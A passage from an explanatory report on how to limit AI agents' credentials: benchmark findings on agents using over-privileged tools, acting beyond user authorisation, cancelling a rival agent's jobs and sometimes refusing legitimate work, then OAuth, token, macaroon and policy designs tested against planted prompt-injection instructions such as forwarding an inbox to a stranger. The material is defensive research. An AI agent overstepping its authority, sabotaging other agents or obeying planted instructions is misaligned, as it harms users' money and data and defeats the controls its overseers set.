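| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 69.1 |
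| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 6.4 |

Kimi K2.5 looks moderate on the original measure but is the worst of these seven models on the broader one. Llama's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9% on the same scenarios, possibly because the two teams ran the model differently and presented the tools in a different order. The ranking of the larger models stayed fairly consistent, but the individual percentages are not very reliable.

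The trade-off for Claude's low rates is that it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means, because it typically tried each ordinary tool once, reported that all three had failed, and stopped. For a bank transfer, many users would prefer an agent that stops there to one that finds another way to get access.

The stakes of the task made little difference. Across the eight models in the rerun, the average rate of premature choices was 24% in healthcare scenarios and 32% in media ones. The kind of extra power mattered more. In the original study, Qwen3.5-397B chose tools that skipped a safety check in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered them, but chose tools that affected more people or systems than necessary in 13.1% of the scenarios that offered those.

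Telling the agent to use the least privilege helps. With that instruction, the rate at which Qwen3.5-397B used powerful tools at any point fell from 77.2% to 53.5%, and it fell to 39.3% when each tool's description also stated how powerful the tool was. General safety training is less reliable. Yang and colleagues tested a small Qwen model before and after training it to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Removing the three powerful tools would have prevented their use entirely, which neither remedy did, and the ordinary tools were sufficient for these scenarios.

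### Acting outside what the user allowed

An agent can also use an ordinary tool for something its user never approved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 real cases of this into 286 tasks, most of them variations on the originals. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions are off limits. The simulated systems don't block the forbidden actions, so only the agent's own behaviour keeps it within bounds. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent posted the user's sensitive code on the forum and then reported the correct fix.

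The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst, and more reasoning made no overall difference. Agents also took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing the job was not a sign that they had stayed within their authority.

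Zhang and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go beyond what the user authorised in one of them. Every task was derived from a case in which an agent overstepped, and every task puts some pressure on the agent to do so again, so the rate for ordinary errands could be far lower. The researchers also missed some overstepping, because they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance.

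Comparisons within the study are more reliable than the overall rate. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when somebody had planted malicious instructions. Much of this behaviour would therefore continue even if prompt injection were blocked. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have reduced overstepping, or agents may have asked more often in runs where they were already being careful. The simulated user also always replied and never approved anything out of bounds, unlike most real users.

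How often an agent oversteps can depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products 500 harmless tasks, for about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. Rates of overstepping ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. The highest rate was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The same model overstepped in only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

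The wording of the request mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. In 76 paired scenarios, removing a statement of what the user permitted raised one model's rate of overreach in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%. In the larger set, where other features of the tasks also varied, the same change added only 2.6 percentage points.

Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent fell into more of its traps than a scripted cautious one. This is a sensible way to compare products, but the results can't be used to estimate how often agents overstep in normal use. *SNARE* (2026) generated coding scenarios to draw out the same behaviour and reports a rate of 19.51%. This is close to Zhang's 19.2%, but probably by coincidence, since easier or harder scenarios would have changed either number.

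*DelegationBench* (2026) criticises Zhang's study for measuring only overstepping. An agent that did nothing would score perfectly on such a test. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) also measures whether agents complete legitimate work. In its 100 tasks, set in simulated company systems, the agent has to find out whether a request is authorised without reading records it has no right to see. The best of 11 model configurations succeeded on 59.8% of the paired tasks. Some models read protected records before checking whether they were allowed to, while others refused work they should have done. On a separate set of tasks that depended on access rules, naming the required checks raised success to between 97% and 100% for all four models tested. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from agents not working out what to check.

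Surveys cover real deployments, but they measure what managers believe. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About a quarter reported an agent taking an action that nobody had approved, and similar shares reported agents reaching data or systems they shouldn't have. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so many respondents could not have known how often these incidents happened. The article's explanation of the results comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches and so has an interest in tighter limits.

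### Agents that share a system

When several agents work on the same systems, one of them may have permission to interfere with another's work. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) simulated this with pairs of agents running the same model. In one setting, each agent had to prepare its own software release by a deadline, and both needed the same limited pool of machines. Each had a written assignment covering only its own release, but the system also let it cancel the other's jobs.

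Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether their list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated what interfering would achieve. Each of three models completed 52 runs in each combination. When the list left out interference, no model interfered in any of the 624 runs, although the tool for doing so was still available. When all three conditions were present, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52.

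These numbers come from a situation designed to reward sabotage. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 runs, and could succeed honestly only in Kanchi's simulations of perfect play. The experiment is better evidence of what causes sabotage than of how often it happens, and it suggests that designers should be careful about which actions they make available to an agent.

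Results for particular models also go out of date quickly. In a second setting, where agents handled security incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 9 of 10 runs when the list stated the effect. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs across both settings. These samples are small, and Kanchi notes that zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Opus also showed signs of having recognised the test. When the newer models explained their refusals, they mostly mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent and much less often the limits of their assignment, so they might still exceed an assignment when nobody seems likely to get hurt.

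Kanchi then added a check that refused any action outside the agent's assignment. In a version of the incident setting where both agents could meet their deadlines, interference by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made the other agent miss its deadline in 15 of 40 runs. The check reduced this to zero. The check could not stop an agent from exaggerating the urgency of its own incident to move up the queue, because that was within the agent's assignment.

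Kanchi argues that organisations can't set permissions task by task, because assignments change hourly and permissions change slowly. Yet the check came close to doing this by looking up the assignment and refusing everything else. It relied on a clear written record of which agent was responsible for what, and a user who types "sort out my bills" has not supplied one.

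## How can a credential be limited to one task?

A credential can carry the kind of written record that Kanchi's check relied on. If a bank's token names the electricity company and a limit of $120, the bank can check every payment request against the token and refuse any that names another payee or exceeds the limit, regardless of why the agent made it. Few tokens in use today are that specific, although most of the technical standards for making them already exist.

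### From approval to payment

OAuth divides the platform's work between two servers. The authorisation server asks the user for approval and issues tokens, while the resource server holds the accounts and accepts the tokens. A bank would normally run both.

On the bank's sign-in page, the user can approve the agent's request, narrow it or refuse it. After approval, the authorisation server sends a single-use code back through the user's browser, and the agent's software exchanges the code for an access token. Hardt explains that the token therefore never passes through the browser, where others might obtain it. Each time the software presents the token, the bank checks that it is genuine, has not expired and covers the request.

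The language model never needs to see the token. It proposes a payment, and the harness attaches the token and sends the request. Because the model never has the token, hidden text in an email can't make the model reveal it.

The check has to run outside the model for a similar reason. A $120 limit in the model's instructions is only text. A planted message can contradict it, and compaction can delete it, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design for the internet company Cloudflare, that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary". The bank's code only has to compare two account numbers, and nothing written in an email can change how it does that.

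A harness can check requests too, and it will catch some mistakes earlier. But it may have bugs, and the bank doesn't control it. Microsoft recommends that every service an agent calls check the agent's permissions again on each call, because otherwise an unauthorized request could get through any service that relies on a check made elsewhere.

The timing of the check also matters if a platform queues requests. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that places an order while it has permission, but whose trading limit shrinks before the order goes out. A system that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it anyway. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects an order approved under an old number. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, but the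 same problem could arise at a bank that accepts payments in the afternoon and sends them overnight.

### Why ordinary scopes are too coarse

A password does not limit what software can do in a user's account, and OAuth did not eliminate passwords completely. Hardt's 2012 standard includes an option in which the software takes the user's password once and exchanges it for a long-lived token. Hardt reserves this option for highly trusted software when no better method is available, and the draft of the next version, OAuth 2.1, omits it.

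Scopes are an improvement, but a platform has to define them in advance, and its list tends to be short. Google's published scopes for Gmail include one that lets an app view all of a user's messages and settings, another that lets it send email as the user, and a third that lets it read, write and send. None is limited to one sender, one conversation or one recipient. An agent that needs to find the electricity bill must therefore be able to read the whole mailbox, including any password-reset messages from the bank.

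Some of Gmail's distinctions are still useful. The scope for reading, writing and sending doesn't allow an app to delete messages permanently, so an agent clearing an inbox could only move them to the bin. Scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, apply only while the user is running the add-on. Google also reviews developers before they can use its broadest scopes, and requires a security assessment if they store the data on servers. That may keep out careless developers, but approved agents still get access to the whole mailbox.

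A household can get around this without waiting for Google by setting up a filter that forwards bills to a separate mailbox and connecting the agent only to that one. The scope is as broad as before, but it gives the agent access to much less mail.

### Putting the payee and the amount in the token

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines an extension that replaces the short name of a scope with structured details. Its main example is a request to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a stated account number. The authorisation server shows these details to the user, puts the approved version in the token, and passes it to the payment system to enforce. The server must reject any request containing a field it doesn't recognise. This is sensible because a server that skipped a misspelled "maximum amount" field would issue a token with no maximum.

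A request can also easily ask for more access than intended, because one that lists several actions and several kinds of data covers every combination of them. An agent that asks to "read and pay" from "current account and savings" is asking to pay from the savings as well. To keep the savings read-only, the agent has to send two separate requests.

For the household's $120 bill, the token could contain the following.

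| Field | Value | What the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | the bank's authorisation server | any token without the bank's valid signature |
| User | the account holder | access to anyone else's account |
| Holder | the household's bill agent, identified by its key | requests without proof of that key |
| Actions | read the current account's balance; make a payment | everything else |
| Payee | the electricity company, by account number | payments to any other account |
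| Maximum | $120 in total | any payment that would take the total above $120 |
| Expiry | 10:15 today, 15 minutes after issue | any request after 10:15 |
| Re-delegation | not permitted | requests to exchange the token for another agent's |
| Renewal | none | requests for a new token without the user |

Standard fields exist for the issuer, the user, the holder's key and the expiry. The payee and the amount can go in a rich authorisation request, but each bank chooses its own names and rules for them. There is no standard field for forbidding re-delegation, so the bank would have to define one and configure its authorisation server to enforce it.

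To enforce the maximum, the bank also has to keep a running total, because the token doesn't change when the agent spends money. The bank has to set aside the amount of each payment as soon as the payment starts. Otherwise an agent could send two payments of $120 at the same moment and have both accepted, even if together they exceed the maximum.

With this extension, a token can cover one payment or a series of them, because the standard lets whoever designs the bank's interface choose the fields. A bank could define "up to $150 a month to this payee, for a year". *Beyond OAuth* objects that every payment needs its own approval, but that is true only of a token written for one payment, as in Lodderstedt and colleagues' example.

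### What happens when a planted instruction arrives

Suppose an attacker hides text in a false electricity bill, claiming that the company has changed banks and giving a new account number. If the model then proposes a $120 payment to that account, the bank refuses it, as it would under Grant B, because the account number doesn't match the token.

The outcome is worse if the agent reads the email before it asks for the token. It then requests permission to pay $120 to the fraudster's account, and the approval screen shows the user a familiar company name and the expected amount. If the user approves, the bank will enforce a token that names the wrong payee.

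The payee should therefore come from a source that an email can't influence. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow the authorisation server to fill in details during approval, for example when a user picks which accounts to share on the bank's own screen. A bank could handle payees the same way. The agent would ask to pay an electricity bill, and the user would choose the company from a list of saved payees. The same care is needed if the agent responds to a refusal by requesting a new token, because the bank's check then depends on the user's attention to the second screen.

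### Tokens that only one holder can use

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anybody who has a copy. A 2023 standard called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties a token to a cryptographic key. The harness keeps the key and uses it to sign a proof for each request, and the bank refuses any request whose proof doesn't match. A copied token is useless by itself. DPoP would have hampered the thieves who stole Drift's tokens, unless they had also taken the keys or could get Drift's systems to sign for them.

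Silverlock points out that the proof covers a request's type and destination address but not its contents, so it doesn't protect the payee or the amount. He wants the harness to finalize the complete request, check it and then send exactly what it checked.

Binding a token to a key doesn't prevent prompt injection, since the agent making the bad request is the token's rightful holder. It also can't fully enforce a ban on re-delegation. An agent that isn't allowed to hand over its token can still make payments at another agent's request, and the bank can't distinguish these from the agent's own payments. The limits on payee and amount still apply to them.

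### Refresh tokens

A refresh token lets an agent get new access tokens without asking the user again, for a period that depends on the platform. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most kinds of software, so an agent could use one to get 8,640 consecutive 15-minute access tokens (4 × 24 × 90).

Access may also last beyond the 90 days, because Microsoft supplies a new refresh token each time the software uses the old one. In *Does the refresh token expires after 90 days*, an exchange on Microsoft's support site, Microsoft employee Mathur (2022) confirmed that software can get "permanent access" by renewing in this way. The old refresh token also keeps working unless the software deletes it. Microsoft's refresh tokens aren't tied to one service, so an agent can use the same one to get access tokens for anything it has permission to reach.

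Other platforms are no stricter. In *0Auth2 keeps expiring despite refresh token*, a customer, bnfofficial, asked why a script kept losing its connection to Dropbox. A Dropbox employee replied that access tokens expire after a few hours but refresh tokens don't. Google's documentation, as a user quotes it in *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, lists six months without use as one reason a token might stop working, but an agent that checks email every day would never reach that limit.

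Short-lived access tokens still have some value. The agent sends them to every service it uses but sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, so a thief who breaks into one of those services gets minutes of access instead of months. The authorisation server can also refuse a renewal, for instance because the user has withdrawn consent. Neither benefit protects against an agent that misbehaves without anyone noticing, because the server will keep approving its renewals.

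The simplest way to limit a credential to a single bill is to issue no refresh token, which OAuth permits. The sample response in Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard includes one anyway, alongside a one-hour access token for a single €123.50 payment. If the bank applies the limit to the user's approval as a whole, renewing the access token doesn't let the agent spend more, but if each new token comes with a fresh limit, the agent can pay again every hour.

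Agents with continuing jobs do need continuing access. Microsoft's security staff suggest giving such an agent a permanent identity with minimal permissions and adding temporary ones for each task. The household's agent could then watch for bills all year but pay them only during the 15 minutes after an approval. Open banking providers have years of experience with how often people will put up with renewing their approval.

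### Passing access along a chain

The household's agent might hand the payment to a sub-agent that specialises in payments. If the user allows this, authority should shrink at each step. The sub-agent needs permission to pay the electricity company but not to see the balance, and its token should expire no later than the first agent's. In general, each agent in the chain should be allowed to do only things that the agent before it may do.

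*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides the standard way to do this. The first agent presents its token to the authorisation server, along with a token identifying the sub-agent, and gets back a new token for the sub-agent. The new token can work by impersonation, where the bank sees only the user, or by delegation, where the bank also sees which agent is acting. Delegation is better for agents, because with impersonation a bank investigating a bad payment couldn't tell from the token whether the user or the software had made it.

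The standard falls short of what a chain of agents needs. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of the new token but don't require it, so the operator of the authorisation server decides whether to limit them. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so if the user cancels the first agent's access, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires. A token can list every earlier agent in the chain, but under the standard that list is only informational. The bank must base its decision on the user and the current agent, even if the request began with an agent it would never have trusted.

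Rich authorisation requests make it harder to check that authority has shrunk. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to tell which of two detailed requests allows more. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. A bank's authorisation server can work this out for the bank's own fields, but no common rule covers a chain that crosses several companies.

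Even perfect narrowing at every step doesn't limit what sub-agents can do in total. If the first agent starts two sub-agents and gives each a token for $120, neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend $240. The bank has to count all their payments against one total. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents, identify limits on accumulated actions and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems.

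### Credentials that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires an agent to contact the authorisation server each time it passes on access. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a credential without asking anyone. They are related to Hardy's capability, the unforgeable ticket for a particular object.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and some text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The bank holds a secret key K and issues a macaroon with an identifier and a signature:

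s₀ = H(K, identifier)

To add a limit, which the design calls a caveat, the agent uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = H(s₀, "payee is the electricity company")

s₂ = H(s₁, "expires at 10:05")

The agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the two caveats and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁. When the sub-agent makes a payment, the bank starts from K, recomputes the sequence and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the payment satisfies every caveat. The sub-agent can add caveats, but it can't remove the expiry time, because it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂.

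Authority can therefore only shrink along the chain, and arithmetic enforces this rather than anyone's policy, which is an advantage over token exchange. But the first agent still has the broader macaroon, so an attacker whose planted instruction reaches that agent can use everything the user originally granted. Macaroons are also bearer credentials unless someone adds a caveat naming the holder, so they are easy to pass on and poorly suited to a rule against re-delegation. The Python Package Index, where programmers publish Python software, uses macaroons for its upload tokens, but platforms that hold email and money mostly use OAuth.

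### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach other services through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the protocol's software kits a month, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems make many such downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users, but the protocol's rules clearly affect a great many agents.

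The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, which builds on the OAuth 2.1 draft, requires the agent's software to send its token with every request. The tool server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for that tool server, and it may not accept tokens meant for other services or pass them on. This blocks one kind of confused deputy problem, in which a token that a user granted for a calendar is used on the mail.

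However, authorisation is optional in the protocol, and these rules cover only connections over the web. Tools on the user's computer take their credentials from the local environment instead. The token that Cursor found at PocketOS was also stored on a machine the agent could read.

Under the specification, software should follow least privilege and request only the scopes it needs, but the procedure for adding scopes makes its token broader with each addition. When an agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the tool server refuses and names the missing scope. The software should then request a new token covering that scope and all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. If the household's agent reads bills in the morning, pays one at noon and adds a payee in the afternoon, its token covers all three by evening. The user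 approves each addition, but the procedure doesn't remove a permission when the work that needed it is over.

The specification's list of underlying standards doesn't include rich authorisation requests, token exchange or DPoP, although optional extensions can add features. A bank that wants to enforce a payee and a maximum amount therefore has to build that into its own tool server. Agents may also ask for refresh tokens. A related Model Context Protocol proposal, *OIDC refresh token guidance*, warns that a malicious program could claim to need long-lived tokens, because software describes itself when it registers. It suggests that authorisation servers make their own checks before issuing them.

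### Signed mandates and delegation tokens

Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy. The mandate covers an exact basket and price if the user is present for the purchase. Otherwise, the user signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. Unlike a token, which grants the platform's permission, a mandate is evidence of what the user asked for, and a shop or bank can keep it in case of a dispute. It limits the agent only if someone in the payment chain refuses purchases that don't match it.

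The shop also signs the basket. If electricity companies similarly signed their bills, the household's software could reject a forged bill before the model read it, provided the software knew which signature belonged to the real company.

South, Marro and colleagues proposed a more general arrangement in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has delegated certain powers to the agent. A service can then check all three instead of treating the agent as the user. The proposal extends existing OAuth systems, which should make it easier to adopt, but as with OAuth, it is still hard to describe the powers precisely enough to enforce them.

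### One agent per task

Silverlock's model for Cloudflare goes furthest in tying access to the task. He defines an agent as a single run on a single task, so tomorrow's run of the same job is a new agent with a new credential. A person first writes a template listing what the job may access. When a run starts, the system allows only access that is both listed in the template and within the user's own authority. The credential expires by the time the task ends, and the agent can't get more access during the run. If it needs more, someone must authorise a new task.

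Access can also shrink partway through a task. In Silverlock's example, an agent has ten minutes to collect a report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. At the start, it may also contact the processor's support desk. Once the agent has fetched the report, and before the model sees any of it, the system cuts off access to the processor and the support desk. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support request. When the agent tries to do this, the harness blocks it. The agent can't put the history in the summary either, because the summary has a fixed format with no room for free text.

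This addresses the danger of an agent reading something private and then sending it elsewhere, which a limit on payees doesn't prevent. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that attackers had taken over, or by a route the system doesn't control. He also has no complete answer for an agent shared by colleagues with different permissions, which might answer one person's question using a document that only a colleague is allowed to read. His article describes a design but reports no trial of it, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network such a system would run on.

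### What is in use and what is still a draft

| Part | Status in late 2026 | What it lacks for the $120 bill |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens and scopes | standard since 2012, in very wide use | payee and amount |
| Token exchange | standard since 2020 | a requirement to narrow |
| Rich authorisation requests | standard since 2023, optional for platforms | shared fields for payments |
| DPoP | standard since 2023, optional for platforms | protection for the request's contents |
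| Macaroons | in use at some services | support from banks and email providers |
| Model Context Protocol authorisation | in use, with a new version since July 2026 | payee and amount; a way to drop old scopes |
| Agent Payments Protocol | published in 2025 | a bank or shop that enforces the mandate |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | research proposal | adoption |
| Cloudflare's one agent per task | reference design | a shared standard |

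Several people are trying to fill the gaps in the standards for delegation chains. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the list of agents a request has passed through. Both are drafts. Anyone may submit a draft to the body that maintains OAuth, and it lapses after about six months unless somebody renews it. The US standards agency NIST has also started a project on identity and authorisation for agents.

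A bank doesn't need to wait for any of this to issue the token in the example. It could define its own fields for payee and maximum, and an agent built for that bank could use them. Building an agent that works with every bank is harder. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that software has no standard way to discover what a platform's detailed permissions look like, so developers have to arrange it with each platform separately. Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes that platforms publish descriptions that software can read. Until they do, an agent provider that wants to support fifty banks has to learn fifty sets of fields, or ask for the broad scope or the login that each bank already accepts.

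## Who works out what a task needs, and how accurately?

Even if every bank offered fields for payee and maximum amount, somebody would still have to fill them in. The user can do that in a few seconds for one electricity bill. It is harder for a request like "sort out my bills", because nobody knows the payees, the amounts or the number of payments until the agent has read the email.

A developer can write one list of permissions to cover every task, or a person can approve each action as it comes up. A language model can instead read the request and write a policy for it, which is a set of rules about what the agent may do. Or the agent can start with very little access and get more as the work requires. Many systems combine these methods.

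### Fixed lists and approvals

A fixed list is easy to review, and planted text can't change it, but the same list has to serve every task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two such lists on an assistant that handled files and email, using 20 office tasks such as backing up important files by email. With no restrictions, the assistant completed an average of 14.0 tasks over five trials. With a list that forbade all changes, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. With a looser list that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2, but the list did not stop it from forwarding emails about security flaws when a planted message asked for them.

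Company security rules usually fall between these extremes. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under progressively stricter rules, including read-only file systems and restricted internet access. The effect on performance and cost varied by model. A fixed list should hinder an agent little when the job never changes. If the household's agent pays only three utility companies, a list of those payees and a monthly cap would probably be enough.

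A person can approve actions that no list anticipated, but people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them, so some products use a second model as the approver. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes an earlier test in which one product's automatic mode approved most out-of-scope actions and never checked many of the changes agents made. As the paper's title states, models check permissions better when they have an explicit statement of what the agent is authorised to do, which somebody still has to write.

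### Writing a policy from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's own system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, descriptions of the available tools, and any information the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there can't influence the policy. Ordinary code then checks each action the agent proposes. If the code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

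In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca's policy forbids deleting email and lets the agent send it only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy is sensibly narrow, but it would block a reply to an urgent message headed "Server down".

With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 without restrictions, so the policies prevented about one in seven of the tasks it could otherwise do. Tsai and Bagdasarian attribute the loss to refusals of steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before filling it. Their simple agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, couldn't find another way, though a newer model might. Conseca blocked the planted request to forward emails in every task except the one that told the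 agent to carry out requests in urgent emails. However, one planted message isn't enough to estimate how many attacks Conseca would stop.

Noyan gives the model the simpler job of choosing permissions from a list of 15, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan trained a small classifier on 500 written requests from an invented company and tested it on another 100. An agent received a permission only if the user's department was allowed to have it and the classifier predicted that the task needed it. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, this removed 84.4% of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Department limits alone removed 27.9%.

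The narrowing also removed at least one needed permission from 23% of the tasks, or 21% when the classifier worked without the department limits. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that a task needs, had to reach 90%. No setting met both conditions. At the settings Noyan used to compare models, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 42%. The trained classifier's rates were 21% and 23%.

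The 84.4% figure makes the system look better than it is, because wrongly removing needed permissions counts in the system's favor, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan compared predictions with labels but didn't have an agent attempt the tasks or test it against attacks, so the study doesn't show how many tasks would have failed or how many attacks would have succeeded.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asks models for more detailed policies. Its test, AuthBench, has 120 command-line tasks, and for each one the model must specify which files an agent may read, change or run. Leading models often left out permissions that a later step required and included others that were sensitive or that the task never used. Making a model more cautious or more generous would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Letting the models reason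 for longer only made each one more consistent in its own kind of mistake.

Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might touch, then checked each item. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little access, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

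Training can also reduce both kinds of error. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model on examples in which each step of a job had the tools and files it required. The precision of the permissions the model gave to sub-agents rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% for files, so about two in five file permissions were still unnecessary. Task completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6%.

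MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, works without a hand-written policy. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it works out which OAuth scopes include others, then searches for the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the task. The result depends on the weight somebody has assigned to each scope, and a task may have more than one smallest grant. For example, the household's agent could find out what is due by reading the inbox or by signing in to the electricity company's website. Each grant allows something the other doesn't, so calling one the "least" privilege requires a judgement about which would be worse to misuse.

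### Starting small and adding access

A policy written in advance can't include what the agent learns along the way. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy as the agent works. Each rule names a tool and limits the values the agent can give it, and the system blocks anything that no rule allows.

In the main example, the user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's "TODOs for the week" email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the system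 blocks the forwarding because no rule allows sending email.

Progent checks every proposed policy change with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of rules allows anything that another set refuses. A change that only narrows the policy takes effect immediately. A change that widens it needs approval, either by a person or through a setting the user has chosen. The solver compares only the rules, so an email that fools the model can't make a wider policy look like a narrower one. In the tests, 6% of changes required approval.

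Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was running. On ASB, a similar benchmark, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. Task completion stayed about the same on both.

These results don't show how well the approval step works, because the researchers approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. The improvement came from the policies the model wrote and from how rarely it proposed dangerous changes. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow payments to just anyone. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that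 hostile text could lead the model to relax its own policy. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

Other systems limit in advance how far access can grow. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, which gives a coding agent a list of extra permissions it may request during a task. If a change to one file affects another file on the list, the agent gets access to the second file and loses it when that part of the work is finished. The agent can't add anything to the list. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which has a model predict the most access a task could require before the model sees any text from the code repository. Sub-agents can receive access only within that limit. Planted text can't raise either limit, but agents also can't get access they really need if nobody predicted that need.

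Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, charges the agent for extra access. The agent has a small baseline of permissions and a budget that refills over time. It can spend the budget on temporary access, up to an outer limit set by its owner. More powerful access costs more, and the price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. The multiplier is

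1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already held)

Suppose the owner's organisation forbids an agent from combining text from strangers, private data, and the ability to send or change things. An agent pays 1.5 times the basic price if it has one of these and 3 times the basic price if it has two. The system refuses to grant the third at any price. The agent can see the prices while it plans, so it can choose a cheaper method or give back access it no longer needs.

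Private data counts for the rest of the session, even after the agent's access to it ends, because the agent may still have it in its context. Strictly applied, this rule would stop the household's agent from working as planned, because the agent reads emails from strangers, those emails are private, and a payment changes something. The user would have to start a second session for the payment and give it only the amount due.

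Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the system, and they acknowledge that agents may not respond reliably to prices. The rerun of the tool-choice scenarios is somewhat encouraging because one model used powerful tools less often when the descriptions included how powerful each tool was.

### Testing what a task can do without

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find out what a task needs by experiment. They remove a tool, run the task in a simulated environment and see whether the agent can still finish. They define how necessary a tool is as

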